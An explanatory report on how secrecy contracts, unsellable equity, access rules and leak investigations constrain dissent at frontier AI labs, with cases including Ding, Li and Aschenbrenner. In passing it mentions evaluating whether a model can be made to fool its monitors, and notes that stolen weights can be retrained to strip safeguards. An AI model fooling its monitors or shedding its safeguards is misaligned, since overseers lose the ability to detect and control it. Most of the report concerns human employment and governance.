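# Leak investigations, confidentiality agreements and dissent inside AI labs

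## What keeps AI lab employees from speaking about their work?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Like most technology companies, they bind their staff to secrecy, and they dismiss people who break the rules. They also acknowledge that their products could become dangerous. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025 twelve companies had published a safety framework, a set of commitments for limiting risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over the AI. Employees carry out those commitments, and an employee who sees the company break one usually knows it from information she has promised not to disclose. Internal dissent, in which staff voice disagreement with company decisions to managers, to the board or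 in public, can therefore conflict with rules meant to protect secrets.

A hypothetical case helps to distinguish the rules. An engineer at a frontier lab is checking the records of a model that the company launched last week. Before any launch, the company's safety framework requires a test of how well the model can break into computer networks, but she finds no result for this one. A colleague explains that the managers were short of time and decided to use the previous model's score. They may have been right, since the two models are similar, but the framework makes no such exception. Customers are already using the model, and nobody outside the company knows that the test was skipped.

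### What insiders know

Outsiders depend heavily on what a lab tells them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, observes that most shared information about developers' practices comes from the developers' own deliberate disclosures, whether voluntary or mandatory. It cites a 2024 index in which fourteen developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, now requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from the models they use internally and to submit summaries every quarter. However, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law does not specify what information about those models developers should disclose.

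The models that labs use internally to write code, generate training data and do AI research are the hardest for outsiders to learn about, and the public may never have heard of some of them. Charnock and colleagues list what outsiders would want to know: how long a model runs without a human steering it, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors, and how many employees have access. An engineer on the right team could probably answer several of these questions from memory. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot reliably find out on their own what internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. The public learns about the capabilities of released models at launch or soon after, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) finds it unclear whether internal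 models go through the same assessment. Labs sometimes volunteer such information. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed test results and disclosed a leap in the model's cyber capabilities.

Many people inside the company lack this knowledge too. Homewood and colleagues describe a gap between the people who implement a safety framework and nearly everyone else, including senior managers, the board and employees on other projects. The engineer's directors may not know that the test is missing.

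Third-party evaluators can close part of the gap. These are outside organisations, such as the nonprofit METR, that labs allow to examine their models or incidents. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher recently spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But evaluators have only the access the lab grants, and one that never saw the launch records would not notice the empty entry.

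Some evidence for the value of insiders comes from other industries. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites figures showing that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud and internal audits 16.5%. Fraud is a familiar offence with laws against it, so these figures do not show that insiders would be as good at catching a hazardous model. The argument that insiders matter in AI rests more on the speed of the field, which leaves regulators little chance of knowing a system as well as the people who built it.

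### Contracts, access rules and dismissal

The engineer signed a confidentiality agreement, or NDA, when she joined. This is a contract that forbids a person to disclose certain information, whether or not the disclosure is critical of the company. She may not tell a friend outside the lab that it skipped the test, and she could not have told him the score if the lab had run the test and the model had passed. The duty continues after she leaves the job. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns (2026) states that current and former employees must not reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of its subject, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. Retaliation means punishing an employee for raising a concern, including when the employer gives a different reason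 for the punishment.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise the company, even if the criticism is an opinion or relies on public information. If a lab announced that it had skipped a test, a confidentiality agreement would no longer stop an engineer from discussing that fact, but a non-disparagement agreement would still stop the engineer from calling the decision reckless.

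Such a clause often appears in an exit agreement, which a company asks a departing employee to sign. The main part is usually a release of claims, in which the employee gives up the right to sue over matters such as an unpaid bonus or the dismissal itself. Companies commonly offer severance pay in return. A departing employee has no job to protect, so the company needs another inducement if it wants new promises of silence.

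Access rules set which systems and documents each employee may open and where the contents may go. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) counts improper system access, mishandling restricted data and unauthorized use of alternative communication channels as misconduct. Under rules like these, the engineer can get into trouble without telling anyone outside the company anything. She might open a restricted folder to see whether the result is there, or start a private chat group with two colleagues to discuss what to do. If she sends the launch records to her home account for safekeeping, OpenAI's policy treats that as theft unless the law protects it.

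Employment is at-will by default in every US state except Montana, which means either side may end the job at any time and the employer need not give a reason. The law makes exceptions, including for discrimination and retaliation for protected disclosures, and an individual contract can promise more. But a company that wants to dismiss the engineer does not first have to prove that she opened the wrong folder. If she is dismissed, she has to bring a claim and produce evidence that her complaint about the test played a part. Many technology workers are not US citizens, and for them dismissal can also mean losing their visa, as Ganz and Koch note. Colleagues who have not been punished themselves may see this and keep quiet for fear that they will be, which is known as a chilling effect.

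### Equity that staff cannot freely sell

Lab employees receive much of their pay as company equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data showing median total pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44–57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity.

Employees earn their equity over time, a process called vesting. Under a common schedule, a grant of 4,800 units vests over four years, with the first 1,200 units vesting after one year and another 100 each month after that. An engineer who leaves after two and a half years has 3,000 vested units and forfeits the other 1,800. Vested equity is pay for work already done, so a departing employee would ordinarily expect to keep it.

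Employees who keep their equity may still be unable to sell it. Staff of a listed company such as Google can sell their shares on the stock market, as Vox explained in a 2024 report on OpenAI, but staff of a private company cannot. OpenAI (2025) warns that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any other transfer is void. Staff therefore wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. A $6.6 billion sale had taken place the previous October. Some employees of private companies sell in separate deals, but at OpenAI those also need the company's consent. The longer a company delays its listing,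 the more easily staff shares and options become a tax and cash-flow problem.

A private company can withhold equity from people who have already left. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes how OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign very broad non-disparagement and secrecy terms or lose their vested equity, a practice that became public in 2024.

The threat of being excluded from staff share sales varies in strength. In Anthropic's sale in early 2026, employees sold less than the $5–6 billion in shares that investors had reportedly wanted to buy. One possible reason, relayed by 金融界, is that some employees expected to do better after a stock market listing. Employees who can wait for a listing have less to fear from exclusion. A listing would also weaken a company's control over share sales. OpenAI filed for one confidentially in June 2026 without announcing a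 date, according to 李 in *IPO前再套现*.

### Four ways to speak up

Which of these restraints the engineer runs into depends mostly on whom she tells.

If she raises the concern inside the company, no information leaves it, and the confidentiality agreement is not usually an obstacle. A lab may even ask for such reports. OpenAI wants staff to raise breaches of its safety framework and gaps in launch processes, among other concerns. How it handles a report depends largely on how it classifies it. An intentional violation of its safety policies is misconduct under OpenAI's rules, and an investigator then gathers documents and interviews those involved. An "AI safety concern" goes to the compliance team, which checks whether the right people made the decision with sufficient information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The matter can end up before a committee of the board,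 or the review can end with a finding that managers made a business decision in the proper way. The managers in the invented case did make a decision, so the matter could well stop there.

At this stage, the engineer is at risk because her employment is at will and, if she searched for evidence, because she may have broken the access rules. OpenAI prohibits retaliation in the same policy, but the company itself is the first to judge whether retaliation has occurred.

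OpenAI tells its staff that they are always free to report to an authority, such as California's Attorney General, without notifying the company in advance, although a confidentiality agreement read alone might seem to forbid taking information outside. Whether the law also protects the employee depends on the statute. In June 2025, before California passed SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues noted that many whistleblower protections cover only violations of law, and that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may not violate any law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the California and EU rules for lab staff.

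She may also doubt that a report would achieve anything. An official without technical training might not understand what the missing test measures, so Ganz and Koch want the receiving agencies to have AI expertise. They call the belief that no action will follow the primary deterrent to whistleblowing, though they offer no figures. If they are right, contracts and dismissals explain only part of why employees stay silent.

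The engineer may be unsure whether the missing test matters, and a friend who evaluates models at a university could quickly tell her whether the old score is a fair substitute. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* classes a disclosure to anyone outside the company and the relevant government bodies as public, so telling the friend counts the same as telling a newspaper. The confidentiality agreement applies in full, however good her reasons, even if she thinks of it as asking for advice.

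The lab has agreed to show certain things to an evaluator it already works with, but that agreement has limits. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that one of the researchers fired in October 2026 said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. A more cautious route is Third Opinion, a service run by Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, through which insiders can consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. Without naming the model or the lab, the engineer could ask when an earlier model's score can stand in for a new test, but would get only a general answer.

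An engineer who gave launch records to a journalist would breach both the confidentiality agreement and the access rules. OpenAI names media leaks as an example of misconduct. A company whose secrets appear in the press may open an internal leak investigation to find out who passed information outside or broke the rules for handling it. The engineer could expect little help from US law, since Ganz and Koch describe protection for public disclosures as unprecedented in the United States.

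An engineer can talk to a journalist without leaking anything. She might say only that her lab's published safety framework looks too weak to her, which discloses nothing confidential. If she has left the company, only a non-disparagement agreement would forbid the remark. If she still works there, the company can in most cases dismiss her for it without relying on any contract term.

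## Why do AI labs guard information, and how do they investigate leaks?

The confidentiality agreements that lab employees sign cover much more than code. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), a lawsuit against a former engineer, describes the agreement that every employee of Elon Musk's AI company must sign. It protects trade secrets, software, designs and know-how, along with any other non-public information that a competitor could use to the company's disadvantage. A rival's sales staff could use the news that a lab had skipped a safety test, so the gap in the engineer's launch records is probably as confidential as the model itself, although losing the model would do far more harm.

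### What a leak would cost

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without paying to develop it, and can retrain it to remove the refusals and other safeguards its developer built in. The developer cannot recall the copy or switch it off. xAI says an advanced model can cost more than hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but the stronger reason to guard the weights is safety. A lab may promise in its safety framework to keep a dangerous capability away from people who want to build weapons, but that promise offers little protection if one of them can steal the weights. Even an employee who took weights home to prove that security was lax would create much the same danger if someone then broke into his computer.

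Training methods are harder to guard because people remember them. These methods include how a lab filters its data, how it connects thousands of chips into one machine, and which of many plausible ideas worked. xAI estimates that the files it accuses its former engineer of taking could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work, though a high estimate helps its lawsuit. Besides the commercial reason for keeping methods secret, a lab has a safety reason if it wants a lead over less careful rivals to give it time for testing.

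The danger of disclosing a security flaw depends mostly on timing, because publishing it helps attackers much more before it is fixed than after. In July 2024 an engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, publicly revealed that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations as plain text, which an intruder could easily read. OpenAI then encrypted them, as Fortune (2024) reported, and the publicity may well have hastened the fix.

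Product plans are valuable to competitors until launch, and leaking them rarely endangers the public. Embarrassing facts, such as a missed test or a broken promise, can drive away customers and damage a company's reputation, but outsiders often benefit from learning them.

Labs nevertheless tend to apply one rule to everything, and they have a decent argument for it. Real documents mix these kinds of information. The launch record with the empty entry may also describe how the model broke into a test network. An employee who sees only part of a project may not recognise which detail would help an attacker, and if each of several thousand people made that judgment alone, some would get it badly wrong. A single rule, however, leaves the judgment to managers, who have their own reasons to overrate the danger of an embarrassing fact.

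### Two engineers and a hacker

Insiders do pose a threat, and the best-documented case comes from Google. Linwei Ding joined the company in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the data centres that train its AI models. In May 2022, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him, he began copying his notes on Google's chips and networking technology to a personal account. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that reconstructed the case from trial evidence. By then he was also pitching his own company to investors in Beijing, and proposed in a slide to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

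Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. In the US Department of Justice's announcement, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, Attorney General Merrick Garland said such theft could put national security at risk. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had such intent or knowledge, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions, though he called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

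Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that the judge sentenced Ding to one year less a day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to him.

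Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports the defence's argument that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law. Ding was convicted of theft despite that argument, but parts of the defence's case remain relevant to how much harm he did. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or even opened the notes after uploading them. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the notes. The case shows that an insider can take a great deal of information from a rich and technically capable company for more than a year, but it is much weaker evidence that a foreign state gained anything.

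The engineer in xAI's lawsuit is Xuechen Li, one of the company's first twenty or so engineers. xAI alleges that he had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he copied confidential files to a personal account in July 2025, three days before he resigned. It also says he admitted this in a handwritten statement with his lawyer present. By early September he faced a restraining order and a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). An order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California barred him from using his existing devices and online accounts, although he could get new ones. Courthouse News reported that OpenAI withdrew the job offer.

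xAI then sued OpenAI too, and lost. Judge Rita Lin ruled in February 2026 that merely possessing trade secrets does not amount to misappropriating them. In June she rejected an amended version of the suit. OpenAI had asked Li about his past projects, which she regarded as a routine part of hiring. If such questions counted as inducing theft, she wrote, employers could face liability whenever they asked about a candidate's past work, a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. The law therefore gives labs strong tools against people who take files and weaker ones against people who take a job elsewhere and bring their experience with them.

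In OpenAI's best-known breach, an outside hacker got into an online forum in early 2023 where employees discussed upcoming technologies, and took details of the company's AI designs. The hacker did not reach the systems that hold user data and the code of the GPT models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public or the FBI because executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and that the incident did not threaten national security. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024. OpenAI told Business Insider that the hacker was a private individual and that it had fixed the underlying flaw.

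Some employees were less reassured by this than their managers were. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* reports that they argued that if a private individual could get in, so could a foreign adversary such as China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of two researchers OpenAI fired in April 2024, had raised a similar concern with the board.

The breach supports the case for tighter security, since a staff forum held secrets worth stealing. It also shows how a lab can treat its own security failure as a secret. If OpenAI had repaired the flaw, publicity would have given attackers little help for most of those fifteen months. But while the breach was secret, employees who thought the company careless could not mention their best example in public.

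### Tents, fingerprints and offline computers

OpenAI tightened its rules considerably in 2025. Most of what outsiders know comes from a Financial Times report that July, which relied on unnamed people close to the company. The new rules centre on a practice that OpenAI calls "information tenting". McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only selected employees may see a sensitive algorithm, and that the rules limit what they can discuss in shared office space. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that even senior staff cannot see into one another's projects. The company also put fingerprint scanners on doors, kept some technology on computers that never connect to the internet, and, according to Futurism's account of the same Financial Times report, strengthened physical security at its data centres.

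OpenAI also made its staff screening stricter. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) says that the effort sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. Distillation needs only the answers that a model gives to its users. If that is how DeepSeek caught up, it could have done so without a disloyal employee, and tents and fingerprint scanners would not have stopped it. The accusation is a reason to watch customers' accounts more closely, but the Ding case is a better reason to restrict what employees may tell one another, for which the accusation is a rather poor one.

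Other labs use less dramatic versions of the same measures. xAI lists background checks, security training that ends in a test, encrypted laptops, and software that looks for data leaving the company. Google's security staff testified at Ding's trial that each day one system captures about three trillion data points on employees' activity and another logs six million uploads and downloads. They gave these figures to explain why nobody had noticed him. A filter that flagged only one transfer in 100,000 would still give Google's investigators sixty new cases a day, nearly all of them innocent.

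### How an investigation proceeds

A leak investigation can start with the company's own logs, a tip, or a news story containing something only insiders should know. xAI says it discovered Li's copying on August 11, 2025, seventeen days after it happened, in a routine review of its security software's logs. Google's security team learned of Ding's presentation in Beijing from someone outside the company, whose identity is still unknown.

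Investigators then work out who had the information. When the trigger is a suspicious upload, they already know whose account it was and only need to establish what the files contained. When it is a news story, they have no name and must work backwards from the text. OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT for this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarises a February 2026 report in The Information that cites one person familiar with the matter. The security team reportedly gives the tool a published article. The tool, which has access to internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who could open them. It is unclear whether this has ever caught anyone. People still do part of the job. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators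 to crack down on leakers from inside* noted that OpenAI had advertised for an investigator to detect insider threats by correlating data from various sources.

Interviews usually follow, but they can achieve little, as Google's first inquiry into Ding shows. According to The Wire China's account, which draws on the investigator's testimony, the security team noticed in early December 2023 that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some of them with information about other employees. An investigator asked him on a video call whether he was planning to leave. Ding said no and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Google suspended his access and went through his laptop's records only after the outside tip, about three weeks later, and then found the rest of the uploads. It collected his devices and referred him to the FBI within days.

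xAI went further into its engineer's private life. It sent Li a demand letter on the day of the discovery and met him and his lawyer twice that week. It then had him sign an authorisation for outside experts to copy his personal devices and accounts. The data that xAI could search for included confidential files, as one would expect, but also any messages or notes about xAI, its competitors, AI in general or his field of work, even where these contained nothing confidential. For a man who had admitted taking files, a wide search may be reasonable. A search on the same terms of someone whom a lab merely suspected of talking to a reporter would turn up every complaint she had ever written to a friend about the company.

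Many investigations end in dismissal without going to court. In February 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, said that it had fired roughly 20 people for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to fire more. A spokesperson told The Verge that Meta forbids leaks "no matter the intent", as quoted in *Facebook parent fires 20 for leaking information* (Roush, 2025). *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* (Shibu, 2025) reports that internal memos and recordings of internal meetings had recently reached the press. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, discussed the leaks at a staff meeting that month, and his remarks also got out. TechRadar's *Meta says it has fired several employees for leaking internal data* quotes them.

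Meta did not say in its statement whether any of the 20 people it dismissed had leaked out of concern about what the company was doing, rather than, say, to pass on gossip. Its rule applies regardless of intent, so it had no need to find out. The dismissals show that Meta enforces its rules, but not whether it suppressed warnings.

### What the evidence can and cannot prove

Logs are good evidence that someone moved a file. They record the account, the time and usually the document, and investigators used them to identify the right person in both the Ding and Li cases. But they are much less useful when someone leaks information in conversation. Suppose a newspaper quotes a memo that 200 employees had opened, and exactly one of them passed it on. If investigators know nothing else, each employee has a 99.5% chance of being innocent. If email records show that five of the 200 had been in touch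 with the reporter, at least four of those five are still innocent, and the culprit may not be among them. The source could also be someone who never opened the memo, because people hear about memos at lunch, and a reporter can piece a story together from several conversations that each revealed very little.

Investigators next look for people who took an unusual interest in the subject. This makes sense when the leak concerns an unreleased chip, but works badly when it concerns a safety problem. The people who read the memo twice, argued about it on Slack and asked for the underlying data will include whoever was most worried, and they may have followed every rule. An AI tool that matches articles to internal messages could make this worse, because an employee who had raised the same concern internally in similar words would look like a strong match. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's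 tool has led to mistakes like this, but the method makes them likely unless its users treat a match only as a reason to ask more questions.

A criminal court has safeguards against weak evidence. In Ding's case, the judge excluded his interview with FBI agents because they had not read him his rights, and the jury had to be sure of his guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A private employer has no duty to give such warnings, and with at-will staff it can usually act on suspicion. An investigator may fail to show that an employee leaked anything but find that she broke an access rule, and the company can dismiss her for that. The broken rule will sometimes be the real reason for the dismissal, but it would also be a convenient pretext for retaliation. That possibility matters for OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

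### Which measures get in the way of dissent

The measures that protect weights hardly affect dissent. The engineer who found the empty entry doesn't need a copy of the model to say that nobody tested it, and a regulator doesn't need one to check her claim. A lab could use offline computers, guarded data centres and limits on large transfers much more strictly without silencing her. If it gave weights the strongest protection it could afford, it would meet the most serious part of the security case.

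Screening before hiring is also mostly harmless to dissent, though it may burden some employees more than others. xAI's complaint mentions Li's Chinese nationality and passport in its first lines about him. According to The Wire China, the China Initiative, a US government programme that the Biden administration ended in 2022, produced a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. A researcher who remembers those cases might reasonably fear that she could be suspected of espionage for a breach that would get her colleagues a reprimand, and might keep her doubts about a launch to herself.

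Logging has a larger effect, because gathering evidence of a problem looks much like preparing to steal. Two days after Ding resigned, Google's systems recorded him trying to open a series of internal documents, some of which he had no permission to see. An employee who wanted to check her facts before reporting a safety violation might leave a very similar trail, and an investigator could not determine her motive from the logs.

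Searching for the sources of news stories burdens dissent more directly, and it does less for security than one might expect. A search that begins with a published article can only find people whose information was published. Ding's uploads and Li's alleged ones would never have prompted one, since neither man was accused of giving files to a newspaper. Journalists are more likely to print an embarrassing memo than a description of how to wire up ten thousand chips, so the memo is more likely to prompt a search. Labs can fairly reply that press leaks sometimes reveal research directions, and that someone who gives a reporter harmless documents may later be careless with dangerous ones. Those are reasons to investigate some stories, but they do not justify searching everyone's messages after each one.

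Compartments are the hardest to judge, because restricting access both protects valuable secrets and hides problems. They make it less likely that one dishonest employee can take everything, as a lab worried about another Ding would want, but they also leave fewer people who could notice a missing test. The engineer in the example found the gap because she could open the launch records, and she understood it because a colleague was free to explain. Under strict tenting, she might have seen only her own part of the evaluation, and the colleague might have broken a rule by answering. Tents also make critics easier to identify. If only eight people knew that the managers had reused an old score, and one of them reported it anonymously to the compliance team, the managers would have only eight people to suspect and would probably remember which of them had objected.

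## Why did OpenAI fire two researchers in April 2024?

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information named both men, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation, and said it was not clear what they had leaked. Silicon UK, summarising that report, added that the firings followed an internal investigation. Hemmadi (2024) sought comment from OpenAI for *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* but got no immediate reply.

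Other outlets could only guess what the two men had allegedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* suggested it might have been news of Q*, an OpenAI reasoning project, because that was the only major recent leak and seemed to fit their work. Aschenbrenner later gave a quite different account.

Little is publicly known about Izmailov's side of the story. The biography on his website says he worked on OpenAI's o1 reasoning models and on its superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. After OpenAI he spent a short time at xAI, became a researcher at Anthropic and accepted a professorship at New York University. His biography does not mention the firing, and there is no public account of what he allegedly leaked. It can't be inferred from Aschenbrenner's story, because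 the two men may have done very different things.

### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner gave his version in June 2024, in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Most of it rests on his word alone.

He joined the superalignment team in 2023 and says he wrote an internal memo that year arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithms. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later the company had a major security incident, which he did not describe, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. They apparently pressed management about security. Within days, he says, he learned that management was very unhappy with him, and human resources gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board. He also says someone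 in human resources told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

By Leopold Aschenbrenner's account, a lawyer took him aside in spring 2024 for a talk that soon became adversarial. The lawyer asked what he thought about progress towards AGI (AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence), how much security it would need, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investigators spoke to a couple of his colleagues and searched his digital records, where they found the document that OpenAI called a leak.

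Aschenbrenner describes the document as a day's brainstorming about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He wrote it around September 2023 and shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. He says he first checked it for anything sensitive and removed a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to internal slides stayed in, but the outsiders could not open it. He sent the document from his work account, and he says it was normal at the time for OpenAI staff to ask outsiders for comments on safety ideas.

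When Aschenbrenner pressed the company to say what was confidential, it reportedly pointed to a single line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 but setting no dates for being prepared. He replies that the planning horizon was no secret, because OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment team four years, which would have ended in mid-2027. This answers the point about the date fairly well, although a research deadline is not quite the same as a forecast of AGI, but it is a weaker answer about the rest of the line. If those words meant that OpenAI expected AGI within a few years and had no timetable for being ready, he had told outsiders something that the company had not announced and might find embarrassing. They may equally have been his own recommendation, and it is impossible to tell without the document.

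He says OpenAI gave other reasons for firing him. It accused him of not being forthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received a document by then more than six months old. It also disliked that he had told outside researchers, including one at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

The most serious part of his account is his claim that the security memo turned a lesser penalty into dismissal. He accepts that OpenAI's main charge was the leak, but he says the company told him that "the reason this is a firing and not a warning" was the warning he already had for the memo. Transformer's headline, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, is broader than what he said in the interview.

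OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner shortly before his first equity would vest. He says the company offered him the equity anyway, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed an exit agreement. He refused. That suggests he valued being able to talk, but it does not make his account accurate, and he also had reasons to want an audience. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, notes that the interview was tied to the launch of Aschenbrenner's investment fund, which he started when he published a 165-page essay about AGI.

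### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI gave its fullest public answer in a July 2024 New York Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including his description of its security. According to Goldman, the company also disputes his account of his departure, and its official reason is still that he leaked internal information.

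Bourgeois singled out one incident, which she said OpenAI had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". She meant the early 2023 hack of the staff forum. The Times reported that Aschenbrenner wrote to the board after that hack and alluded to it in the interview. But OpenAI told its staff about the hack in April 2023, and Aschenbrenner joined a team that did not exist until July. He says the incident he described happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, so he must have been working there already. A footnote to Patel's transcript adds only that an item previously linked there was not the incident he meant. Either someone has the order of events wrong, or OpenAI had a second serious incident, which nobody has publicly identified and which its answer about the forum hack does not address.

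Bourgeois's denial is also compatible with Aschenbrenner's account. Bourgeois said that Aschenbrenner's concerns did not lead to his departure. Aschenbrenner attributes his departure to a warning HR gave him for taking those concerns to the board. A manager who welcomed the memo but thought he should have gone through his superiors could believe both statements. Patel suggested this defence in the interview, saying that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, but found it odd to treat the board as an outsider when its job is to check that the company follows its mission.

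Former and current colleagues gave Goldman mixed descriptions of Aschenbrenner. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the time, praised him for taking responsibility for a neglected project. A current researcher said he was alarmingly willing to anger his superiors. Aschenbrenner admits that he was probably annoying about security and not always diplomatic. These accounts make it easier to believe that managers wanted him gone, but they fit his explanation of the firing and OpenAI's about equally well.

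### The failed removal of Sam Altman

Much of the early coverage linked the firings to November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman and took him back within days. Former director Helen Toner testified in court in May 2026 that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to its oversight (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

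The law firm WilmerHale then investigated for the new board. According to The Decoder, two of the new directors said the firm's findings showed that safety concerns had not required a change of leadership. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and the firings became public the following month.

Aschenbrenner had links to the side that lost the fight over Altman's removal. Sutskever co-led his team, and The Information described Aschenbrenner as Sutskever's ally. Aschenbrenner says he also refused, despite pressure, to sign the staff letter that called for Altman's return. He thought the board had lost too much trust to stay, but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. Very few employees refused to sign. Patel put the number at about eight, which Aschenbrenner neither confirmed nor corrected.

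None of this shows that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for taking the wrong side. Jan Leike, the team's other head, says he did not sign either. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Leike stayed until he resigned in May. Aschenbrenner also says that OpenAI promoted him a few months before it fired him. If the promotion came after November, it is evidence against the idea that managers had already singled him out.

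The lawyer's reported questions are weak evidence for the opposite view. The investigators had not yet found the safety document, so their questions about the board crisis may be less strange than they seem. If they were looking for someone who had talked to the press about the crisis, they would naturally have asked what he was doing that week. Questions about his team's loyalty are harder to explain this way. It is not publicly known what started the investigation, and knowing that would probably help more than reasoning from the dates.

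### Did he break a rule?

Aschenbrenner could have broken a confidentiality rule and also lost his job partly because of the memo, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

Determining whether he broke a rule would require the document as the three researchers received it, the confidentiality agreement he had signed, and any policy OpenAI had in 2023 on asking outsiders for feedback. If that policy required a manager's approval and he had none, he broke it, even if the document was harmless. Evidence that colleagues did the same would not help him much, although it would raise the question of why OpenAI enforced the rule against him. Emails in which managers approved such exchanges or took part in them would help him more, because they would suggest that the company had allowed the practice.

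From the public evidence, a minor breach looks more likely than a serious one. Aschenbrenner has identified the line that he says OpenAI objected to, and the company has not publicly pointed to anything worse. But its silence is weak evidence, since an employer can hardly quote publicly from a document it considers confidential. OpenAI may also not want to discuss a former employee's conduct in the press.

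### Did the memo influence the decision?

The full text of the shared document would reveal little about why OpenAI chose to fire him. The useful records are the written warning, the notes of the meeting where he was fired, and the messages between the people who made the decision. If the notes cite the earlier warning as the reason for firing him, he is right on the central point, whatever he sent to the three researchers. If the decision-makers never mentioned the warning and decided to fire him as soon as they found the document, OpenAI's denial would look much more credible.

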